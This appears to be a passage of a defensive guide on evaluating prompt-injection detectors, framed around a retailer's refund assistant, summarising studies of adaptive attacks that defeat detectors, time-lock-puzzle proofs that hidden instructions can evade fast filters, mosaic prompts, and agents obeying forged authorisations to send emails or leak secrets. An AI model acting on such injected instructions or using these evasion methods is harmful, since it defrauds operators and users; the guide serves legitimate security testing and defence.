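The retailer has to decide how much to assume the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can inspect a model's internal workings, those who see its output along with probabilities, and those who see only the final output. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design of the system, a principle that goes back to Kerckhoffs's work on ciphers in 1883. This is reasonable here because anyone can download Prompt Guard or Protect AI's detector and practise against it.

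The feedback an attacker gets matters as much as what he knows. After each attempt he might see a confidence score, a message saying he was blocked, or only that no refund arrived. The test should also specify how many attempts he gets, over how long, and with how much computing power, since allowing ten thousand attempts instead of ten makes it a different test.

An attack succeeds only if it gets past the detector and the assistant obeys it. Suppose the retailer tries 100 hostile warranties. The detector flags 60, and the assistant obeys 10 of the remaining 40. The detection rate is 60%, but the attack success rate for the whole system is 10%. Rewording the attacks may get more of them past the detector but leave them too weak to divert the model, so that fewer succeed. A test of the detector alone would count those harmless attacks as successes.

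A test of the whole system should also record whether honest customers get the help they ask for. He and colleagues measure the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes, both without an attack and while under attack. An assistant that gives up whenever a file looks odd would have a very low attack success rate, but it would not help the customer with the cracked kettle.

Testers also have to check that successful attacks are real. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attackers sometimes learned to produce text that scored well without achieving the goal, so they verified the attacks by hand. They also warn that a model used as a judge can be fooled. For a refund, testers can easily avoid this by checking the payment record to see whether the money went out.

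### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published the broadest test of this kind in October 2025. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods chosen and tuned for each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero. The automated attacks used gradient methods, which use a model's internal calculations; reinforcement learning, which rewards an attacking model for success; and search, in which a language model revises earlier attempts. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

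Defences that rely on prompt wording or model training stopped few of the search attacks. Two defences that add or rearrange instructions in the prompt let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but more than 95% of the search attacks. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

For the detectors, the researchers used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's. The search method could query the system up to 800 times per scenario and received the detector's decision and confidence score after each attempt. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, including those for MELON, which compares two runs of the agent. Model Armor is Google's own screening service:

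| Detector | Standard attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median attempts before first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The search attack succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of the four input detectors and in 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. But the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. With Prompt Guard, the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as without it, but the detector barely reduced the standard attack's success rate. The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate how hard PIGuard was to beat.

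The results also depended on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios when there was no detector, 56% against Model Armor and 49% against PIGuard. Prompt Guard didn't lower the 75% rate.

Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging many harmless notes. According to Nasr and colleagues, adding more detectors doesn't solve this, since their attacks got past combinations of several.

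### DataSentinel and MELON

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel, the known-answer test with a specially trained detection model, against adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues later attacked it with reinforcement learning. They gave the main model one task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and tried to make it do another, such as identifying spam, without DataSentinel detecting the attack. They succeeded in every case, and the model's accuracy on the attacker's task was above 80%, about what they would expect from an undefended model.

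The attacking model did poorly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them. If the evaluation had stopped early, DataSentinel would have looked secure.

Zhu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.24% against MELON with GPT-4o. Nasr and colleagues reached 76% with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, using a search attacker that had no information about the defence. The rate rose to 95% when they gave the attacker full knowledge of the published method. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing which neutral request it uses for the second run, but secrecy would apparently have stopped only a minority of these attacks.

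### People and automated attackers

Participants in the competition wrote their own injections for 40 challenges. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool requests as it worked. They produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors and 69 on MELON.

People and the search method both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while every scenario had at least one person who succeeded. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because up to a few hundred people worked on each scenario while the search ran only once. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search method.

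The share of individual submissions that succeeded is much harder to interpret. On one task with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without a defence and 23.8% worked with the detector Prompt Guard in place. The detector is very unlikely to have made the attack easier. Participants may have solved the undefended version and reused what they learned, or better attackers may have spent more time on the defended one. An open competition also attracts beginners and people who submit the same text repeatedly, which lowers the success rate without making the system safer.

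### How far the results apply to an operator

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken, not how much work that takes, so they gave their attackers large budgets. The standard attack used one template, while the search could try hundreds of texts. Part of the gap between 0% and 71% for PIGuard therefore comes from the number of attempts rather than cleverer wording. They also warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they followed each defence's original tests and used several different test collections. Even within AgentDojo, they dropped some of the attacker's tasks for Protect AI's detector because it had redacted the data the attacker was supposed to steal.

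The retailer has two advantages over the test conditions, though both are smaller than they appear. It would never show a customer its detector's confidence score, but an attacker can get scores from his own copy of a public detector. It might also notice an account that sends 46 strange messages about one coat, but the attacker can spread his attempts over many accounts.

The researchers still consider detectors worth using as part of a defence because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most attacks on the public web still seem to be of that kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Any agent that visits such a page can encounter the text, and the attacker may never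 learn which detector blocked it. But according to Help Net Security, one widely distributed injection that Forcepoint found may have been a deliberate test to identify vulnerable systems before a more damaging attack.

### Detectors that passed their developers' own tests

Two of the detectors that read a model's internal state, PIShield and BASIS, came out alongside or after these results, and their developers did test them against adaptive attackers.

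Zou and colleagues gave their attacker complete access to PIShield's probe and to the protected model. The attacker used a gradient method to revise each injection over 100 steps, aiming to make the probe score it as clean and the model produce the attacker's output. On 100 samples from each of four collections, PIShield missed 2% of the attacks in one collection and none in the other three. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two aims conflict, because text that pushes the model towards the attacker's output also looks more like an instruction when the probe scores it.

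Zou and colleagues' attack on the probe was fairly weak, even though it had full access. They used one gradient method with default settings and did not test the probe against search-based or human attackers. Nasr and colleagues call gradient methods for language models unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on the text. DataSentinel, another detector, had passed a similar test before an attack using reinforcement learning broke it.

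Qin and colleagues attacked BASIS with two methods, one based on gradients and one on genetic search, and gave both access to the probes' scores. In the hardest case, the gradient method targeted the probe that predicts whether an injection will take over the model. Without BASIS, 45 of the 50 attacks would have succeeded. BASIS caught 33 of these, so 12 of the 50 succeeded (24%), compared with 0.6% of attacks that hadn't adapted. In the other three cases, BASIS blocked every attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

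These experiments covered one model, one task and one version of the developer's instructions, with 50 samples per case. By the rule for rare events, no misses in 50 attempts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6%. Qin and colleagues accept that an attacker with this much access can weaken BASIS. Their result is more informative than a perfect score would have been, because it shows where the method weakens and by how much.

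### A longer campaign against nine configurations

Short tests can also mislead when the attacker adapts. For *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of an assistant, one of which had no defence. The assistant's system prompt contained three secrets, such as an access token, and the attacker tried to extract them through ordinary conversation. Both the attacker and the assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off. The attacker sent ten messages in each round and used the replies to choose the next ten.

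Fixed rules scored each reply from 0 to 1. Each secret added 0.30, the assistant's assigned name added 0.10, and each long phrase copied from the system prompt added 0.05. Deep and colleagues treated a score of 0.9 as a critical leak because a reply with all three secrets would reach it.

After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, no defended configuration had reached that level. The researchers then let the attacker continue for up to 500 rounds:

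| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Input screening by fixed patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |

Input screening failed first, after about 390 attacks. In every configuration that broke, the scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. A retailer that stopped its test after 250 attacks would have seen only minor leaks and no sign that the screen was about to fail.

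The two configurations that also filtered the assistant's output leaked nothing. With all the other defences combined but no output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10, too low to include a secret. Deep and colleagues write that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, yet this combination went 500 rounds without a critical leak. Layering defences may therefore help more than the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest, at least against an attacker trying to extract a fixed piece of text.

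The study has some weaknesses. Deep and colleagues repeated the long campaign only for the configurations with an output filter, so chance may partly explain the order in which the others broke. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, and the paper recommends that company's product for verifying defences. Extracting a secret also differs from obtaining a refund, because a program can easily recognise a copied token, while an improper refund looks much like a proper one.

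### Thousands of attacks may be one attack

Vendors often say they have tested a product against thousands of successful attacks. Results that He and colleagues published in November 2026 are a reason to ask how many of those attacks differed from one another.

Researchers ran two published attack tools on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections. One tool succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and the other on 33.39%. The researchers then retrained Qwen3-4B separately on each tool's successful attacks and tested the two retrained models against three unfamiliar kinds of attack. Under the most effective kind, the model trained on the more successful tool's attacks followed 47.5% of injections, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on the other tool's attacks.

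*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) gives the counts behind these figures. The more successful tool had collected 7,132 working attacks from 560 practice tasks, and the other had collected 4,282. The final test used only 40 tasks, and the difference between 19 hijacked tasks and 11 is small enough for luck to have played a part. The researchers had also picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. Still, the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

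He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to mode collapse, in which a model trained by reward settles on a narrow range of outputs. Once a tool finds a strategy that works, repeating it brings more reward than looking for another. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same idea.

PIPETTE rewards a successful attack for using a strategy that its collection doesn't yet contain. Agents trained on its attacks obeyed almost none of the injections in static tests, but attackers who kept revising their text for around 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before, so its improved resistance didn't come from refusing ordinary tasks.

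The experiment trained the agent itself, not a separate detector. But small classifiers also learn from collections of attacks, and they would probably gain little from 7,000 rewordings of a few strategies. Rewordings add little to a test set either. If 900 of 1,000 attacks use one strategy, a detector that recognises only that strategy will score 90%.

### How well frontier models resist

A model that ignores injections reduces the harm from those the detector misses. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. Safety classifiers designed for chat also did poorly on injections in material that an agent reads. Explicit refusals were rare, so an operator who counts refusals in the logs will miss most attacks, including those the model ignored without refusing.

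Deep and colleagues also tested three widely used models with their normal safety settings but no other defence. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each disclosed all three secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also disclosed all three, but its highest score took 300 rounds. These round counts don't reliably measure resistance, because each model played both attacker and defender. Claude may have held out longer because it faced a weaker or more reluctant attacker.

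Developers' own reports have a similar difficulty. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested a new model with an automated attacker that had learned from a wide range of techniques, some taken from its own public competitions. Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents at work on programming and personal tasks. In each, it placed an injection where an outsider could plausibly have written one, replayed the record from that point with the new model, and counted the attack as successful if the model did what the attacker wanted.

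This is a stronger test than a fixed list, but the report advises caution about comparing models. Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Claude models, so a different model might resist only because the attacks suit it less well. Replaying another model's record can also cause odd behaviour unrelated to security. Because the attacker's goal had to be achievable in one turn, the test does not cover attacks that unfold over a long task.

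Security companies also publish results, and they have an interest in alarming ones. PromptArmor, the company, shares its name with the judging detector described earlier. Its *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, and claims to be the only known benchmark with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, Gemini 4 Carbon had a perfect score on every earlier benchmark and was still vulnerable to a better attack.

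### Reporting the results

Suppose the retailer hires testers to obtain improper refunds in 60 scenarios. They know which detector it uses, see only what a customer would see, and can try each scenario up to 200 times. The payment record decides whether they succeeded. The numbers are invented:

| Attempts allowed per scenario | Refund paid, no detector | Refund paid, with detector |
|---|---|---|
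| 1 | 12 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| 10 | 31 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| 200 | 54 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

A vendor could truthfully say that the detector cuts attack success from 20% to 3%, and a critic that attackers still succeed in 63% of scenarios. The retailer needs all three rows because the most relevant row depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before someone stops him. If the retailer suspends accounts after ten suspicious messages and attackers can't easily open new ones, that is the middle row.

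The report should give the false alarm rate at the same cut-off, measured on the retailer's own ordinary messages. Otherwise the vendor can improve the last column by lowering the cut-off until the detector also blocks many legitimate refund requests. The report should also name the versions of the model, the detector and the system prompt, since the results for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed widely with the same detector.

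Tests should report separate figures for each attacker goal. *CounterSteer* (2026), which tests a defence that acts on a model's internal state, never pools attacks that hijack a tool with attacks that change the details of a tool request, because the defence and the adaptive attacker affect the two differently. For the retailer, the first might be a refund that nobody asked for, and the second a genuine refund sent to the wrong account. An average across both could hide a complete failure to stop the second type.

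Changing one thing at a time also helps. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method of this kind, based on a study of 14 models. If the retailer switches to a new model and a new detector in the same week, and the success rate drops from 63% to 40%, it can't tell which change caused the drop. It should also run the old detector with the new model.

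Even a result of zero successful attacks should be reported with its test conditions. If testers failed in all 60 scenarios, their true success rate could still be as high as 5%, and better testers might succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can fail to show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is robust. They advise developers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand, make it easy for others to try, and tell human testers about every defence in the system. The retailer could start with the staff who wrote its refund rules, since they already know which excuses work on people.

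## Why screening inputs cannot catch everything

Tests against adaptive attackers show that existing detectors fail, but a better detector might still succeed. Several researchers argue that no detector could catch every attack, for four reasons: the meaning of a text depends on its context, a small detector can miss what a large model can interpret, no general method can predict what a text will make a system do, and detectors have the usual faults of learned models.

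These arguments establish different things. Some show that an attack must exist in theory, which is not a great worry if nobody can find it. Others show that attacks are easy to find, which is a serious problem. Others show only that present detectors fail, which may be temporary.

### The same sentence from different people

Suppose the retailer's assistant reads a sentence stating that an order arrived damaged and should be refunded in full. Whether the assistant should act on it depends on who wrote it and about which order:

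| Where the sentence appears | Who wrote it | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Order record | A warehouse worker who inspected the returned kettle | Pay the refund |
| Chat | The customer, about her own kettle | Treat it as a request and check the damage |
| Attached file | A stranger who wants money for an order of his own | Ignore the instruction |
| Order record | A warehouse worker, about a friend's undamaged coat | Refuse |

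A detector that reads only the sentence gives it the same score in every row, so whatever the cut-off, the retailer must either flag the honest worker's instruction or let the stranger's through.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection by authorisation instead of wording. The text must come from a source without the authority to give instructions, and the resulting action must fail to serve the user's objective. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the recipe's oven temperature comes from a source without that authority, but using it serves the user's objective, so it isn't an attack.

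Whether a text counts as an injection can also depend on the user's question. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a set of tests for agents, bases the distinction on which source has authority over the decision. If a retailer's staff ask whether a refund is due according to the inspection record, a false damage claim planted to change the answer is an injection, but the same claim is the correct answer if they ask only what reason the buyer gave.

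Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, turn this kind of ambiguity into a proof. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Imagine one situation in which she did approve it and another in which an attacker invented the approval, and suppose the assistant has exactly the same information in both. It must then pay with the same probability, p, in both:

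chance of paying the attacker = p

chance of refusing the honest employee = 1 − p

The probabilities of the two kinds of mistake always add up to 1, so even a more intelligent assistant can reduce one only by making more of the other. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that such a pair of situations always exists. If the assistant can look up the approval in the expenses system, the two situations are no longer identical. The argument therefore shows that some attack always exists for an assistant that acts on claims it can't check.

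Their experiments suggest such attacks can also be easy to find. They tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose user had authorised it only to read and summarise, and counted an attack as successful if the assistant sent an email. Their original test emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases. An automated attacker that knew the assistant's system prompt then made three runs at each of 150 scenarios, trying up to 15 versions of an email per run. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, and its first email worked in 61.4%. Most often it forged an earlier message in which the user gave permission.

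Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the Prompt Guard classifiers 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. The original Prompt Guard separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 with 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. This result is less general than the proof because Meta trained these classifiers to detect other things. A classifier trained on such emails would probably learn to detect claims of authority, but it still couldn't determine which claims were true.

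Source labels weaken the argument from context because they distinguish the first three rows of the table. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, describes a ranking of input channels based on OpenAI's published rules for its models. By default, text from a lower channel must not override an instruction from a higher one, however official it sounds. Under this rule, a message forged to look like the user's has no authority, because it arrives inside somebody else's email.

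Labels don't settle the case in the last row, where the order record is a trusted source but the worker is abusing his access. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) makes this point with the example of an email from an attacker inside the organisation. Even when a source is trusted, the user's task and the organisation's rules still limit which of its instructions are authorised.

The model also has to respect the ranking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that training models to do so reduces injections but does not eliminate them. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, such training seems to have made matters worse. When the user had authorised only reading, a model trained to resist injections replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the model it was based on.

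Explicit limits from the user made the models less likely to send unapproved emails. When a colleague's message asked for both a permitted task and an unapproved email to an outsider, GPT-5.2 sent the email in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had already said that outside emails needed her approval, the rates fell to 12% and zero.

### A detector weaker than the model

A large model may be able to decode a message that a small input filter can't read. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case, a filter much faster than the model can't overcome this disadvantage.

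The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The puzzle's maker picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n:

s = r^(2^t) mod n

Anyone who knows only r and n has to do the squarings one after another, and using more computers doesn't help. The maker knows p and q, so he can shrink the exponent first:

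e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

s = r^e mod n

In a toy example, p = 5, q = 7, r = 2 and the puzzle takes a million squarings. The maker reduces the exponent to 16 and finds the solution, 2¹⁶ mod 35 = 16, with four squarings. In a real puzzle, the primes are so large that nobody can work them out from n.

The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution s to a puzzle as the key. After some processing, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random bits. Software that generates text with a language model uses random bits to pick each token. The attacker supplies the disguised bits instead and gets an ordinary-looking prompt, such as a question about a kettle. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell these bits from random ones, so it can't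 tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. For each such source, there is a way to write hostile prompts and a model that follows them, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the hostile prompts from the innocent ones. This assumes that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

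*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) concludes in its published version that filtering takes about as much computing as the model itself, along with access to its internals. This conclusion goes further than the paper's theorem. If the model can take t steps, the theorem covers filters limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model could take a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million steps, but not one with half the model's computing power.

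A bigger limitation is that the proof relies on a model built to solve hidden puzzles. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues accept that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good reply to a regulator who wants one filter for all models, but the retailer only needs a filter for its own assistant. The title of Quanta Magazine's 2025 article about the result, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, is therefore too strong.

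Weaknesses that seem contrived are sometimes exploited in practice. Ball and colleagues mention a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, programs that hold and move digital money, which experts had considered a theoretical edge case until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. In an experiment, they also found that encoding a jailbreak helped it get past small filters. This experiment, rather than their theorem, is the evidence that some attacks on weak filters take little effort.

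The main theorem does not cover a filter that is as capable as the model or one that reads the model's internal state. Anthropic's probes read internal state, which the retailer cannot do because it has no access to its supplier's model. A judging model as capable as the main model would avoid the problem of hidden puzzles, but Ball and colleagues ask who would make sure that the judge behaved well. They also prove that even a filter much stronger than the model fails if the model and the attacker share a secret key, which would require someone to sabotage the model in advance.

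They also prove a similar theorem about checking outputs, which applies when the harm itself is hard to recognise. This is consistent with the success of the output filters that Deep and colleagues tested, because those filters only had to look for a few known secrets, whereas an input filter has to handle an unlimited number of phrasings.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a different limit in *The Defense Trilemma*, for defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. They assume that the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that a small change in the prompt makes only a small change in the rewritten version. If a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to a prompt on the border with the unsafe ones, the defence changes none of the prompts in the series. By continuity, it can't change the border prompt either, and that prompt isn't strictly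 safe.

Bhatt and colleagues need stronger assumptions to show that clearly unsafe prompts get through as well as borderline ones, which may do little harm. They don't rule out safer training, a different architecture, or a defence that makes the system less useful.

### Predicting what a text will do

A prompt can describe a program, and no general method can predict what every program will do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this limit to screening using Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the behaviour of programs.

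Whether a program would pay a refund is undecidable, meaning that no checker can determine it correctly for every program. Any program Q that pays no refunds can be extended to pay one after it finishes. The extended program pays a refund only if Q finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether a program pays a refund could also tell whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

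The theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose memory and inputs are limited. The retailer's assistant stops after a maximum number of tokens, so the retailer could test a message on a copy of the assistant that can't pay anyone. This would take about as much computation as running the assistant itself, and a single run might miss an attack because the output varies. Undecidability helps explain why malware detection, which Glukhov and colleagues give as a parallel, is still difficult after decades of work, but it doesn't show that attacks are easy to find, or even that every real screen must fail.

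Their separate proof about outputs does cover systems of limited size. If the user might know a secret code, and the model can follow instructions to write in it, any harmless-looking reply could encode a harmful one. A censor who wants certainty must then allow every reply or none. They have no equivalent proof for inputs.

### Splitting a task into harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack they call a mosaic prompt, which doesn't depend on codes or undecidability. A user divides a forbidden task into permitted ones, requests each in a separate conversation and combines the results. Their examples include malicious software built from functions that are harmless on their own.

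At the retailer, a customer with an undamaged tea set could open six conversations and claim $40 for one broken cup in each. Each claim is plausible, and a detector that checks one message at a time has no access to the other five. This takes little effort and no technical skill. The retailer might notice the pattern by comparing conversations, but a better detector for single messages wouldn't help.

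Splitting a request isn't always practical, because the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who asks for a forbidden text one letter at a time must already know the text. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model with only two permitted replies could reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time, if it followed the necessary instructions. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. So an attack can be possible with almost any set of permitted replies and still be too much trouble for most people.

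### Detectors are learned models too

A classifier is trained on a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so it may be badly wrong about texts unlike its training examples. An attacker can search for an unfamiliar text that the classifier lets through and the assistant still follows.

Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors share the weaknesses of other neural networks. They cite 2017 work on image recognition showing that an attacker could fool a classifier and its detector at the same time, and they observed the same pattern with prompt injection. Apart from Google's proprietary Model Armor, the input detectors they attacked were similar small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

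This evidence shows that current detectors fail and that an attacker with good feedback can find the failures with little effort. It doesn't prove that every future detector's weaknesses will be as easy to find. Going back to fixed rules wouldn't help, because they miss reworded attacks.

Detectors with different weaknesses may catch more attacks when combined. Munirathinam reports that his detector for reworded attacks caught 19 of 20 texts at first, but none after the attacker adapted to its table of synonyms. Another detector, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, also dropped from 100% to zero against attacks designed to evade it. The full set of detectors in his tool still caught all 20 texts that had evaded the style detector. However, those texts were designed to evade only that one detector, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several.

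### What an incomplete screen is worth

The theorems concern the worst possible attack, while most attackers are ordinary people with limited time and money. Suppose the detector flags each attempt with probability t, independently of the others, and the assistant obeys whatever gets through. An attacker then needs on average

1 / (1 − t)

attempts to succeed once. This comes to 10 attempts at a detection rate of 90% and 100 attempts at 99%. If each attempt costs him $1 in time and new accounts, a $50 refund costs $10 to steal in the first case and $100 in the second. The better detector still misses one attempt in a hundred, but it makes stealing a single refund unprofitable. The benefit is smaller if he can reuse a successful text, because he can then spread the $100 over many refunds.

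David C expects attackers to have to refine their attacks, so a retailer that logs and investigates failed attempts may discover a campaign before it succeeds.

A spam filter can be useful without catching everything. If it removes 99 of every 100 unwanted emails, the inbox becomes usable, and each one it misses usually takes the reader a few seconds to deal with. The comparison is weaker for screening inputs to an AI system that can issue large refunds, because a single miss can be expensive.

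### Whether prompt injection can be solved

OpenAI's published view of screening is fairly pessimistic. Its *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering (manipulating someone into a harmful act, as phishing emails do). In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a post in which OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

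OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In the post's example, an email that looked like a routine follow-up on a company restructuring claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee records and submit the details to an outside address. In tests with one user request, the attack worked half the time.

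The post compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds. His employer gives him rules but expects some customers to mislead him, so software limits how much he can pay out. OpenAI wants designers of AI agents to similarly limit the damage from a successful attack. It also relies on the model's own resistance, and reports that safety training defeats most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of, though it gives no figures.

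According to The Decoder, OpenAI finds firm guarantees "challenging" but is optimistic that finding attacks early and responding quickly can greatly reduce the risk. The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading. One important difference is that a con artist has to deceive each employee separately, while a text that works on one copy of an assistant may work on all of them, and even on other companies' models. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent their most effective emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 unchanged to assistants running on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the emails succeeded in 63.3% and 92.6% of cases, respectively.

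David C and OpenAI both doubt that a complete solution will come, but for different reasons. David C is concerned that language models don't separate instructions from data, though a new architecture might change that. OpenAI is concerned about deception, which would remain a problem even with perfect separation, because a false claim can mislead a model that treats it only as data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that separation isn't enough, but they don't consider defences futile, since an assistant can check some claims against records or ask the user.

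The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as prompt injection. Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop an instruction hidden in a kettle's warranty, but not a customer's false claim that his parcel never came, which can also deceive human staff.

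## Limiting the harm from an attack that gets through

Some attacks will get past the retailer's screen, and the assistant will obey some of those. An attacker who can keep trying is also more likely to overcome the model's own resistance. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which automated attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

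The retailer's expected loss is

n × (1 − t) × g × L

where n is the number of attacks, t the detection rate, g the share of missed attacks that the assistant obeys, and L the loss from each success. With 100 attacks a day, t = 0.9, g = 0.5 and L = $200, the retailer loses $1,000 a day. If its payment software caps these refunds at $20, the loss drops to $100, as much as if the detection rate had risen to 99%. An attacker can lower t and raise g by rewording his message, but rewording doesn't affect the cap.

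A smaller possible loss also means fewer reviews. With the $20 cap, a $2 review is worthwhile only if the chance that a refund request is an attack exceeds 10%, up from 1%. The retailer can therefore set a more lenient cut-off and delay fewer honest customers.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. David C advises designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. For example, no message can make an assistant change a customer's payout account if it has no tool for doing so.

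The retailer can start by limiting its assistant to what customers can already do on its website. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a furniture retailer's chatbot that files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders, all of which customers could do themselves. It suggests restricting the chatbot to the customer's own data for the whole session. Someone who tricks this chatbot into cancelling his own order gains nothing, because he could have cancelled it himself. The retailer shouldn't let its assistant make exceptions to the return period, because the man with the coat would gain from tricking it into making one.

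A login to the payment system gives the assistant too much access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The assistant needs only a function that refunds one of this customer's orders to the card she paid with.

Software has to enforce these limits, because a model may ignore limits in its prompt. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test in which agents made unauthorised tool calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt restrained them. A list of permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rates to between 4.0% and 37.0%. As one would expect, the rate was zero when software made the forbidden tools unavailable to the agent.

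*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" policies, and recommends enforcing rules in software wherever they are defined precisely enough. Even a model that recognises an attack may comply with it. In a test in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), 25 of 509 responses that carried out a tool call also stated that the claim behind it was forged. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not carry out the call once they had detected the forgery.

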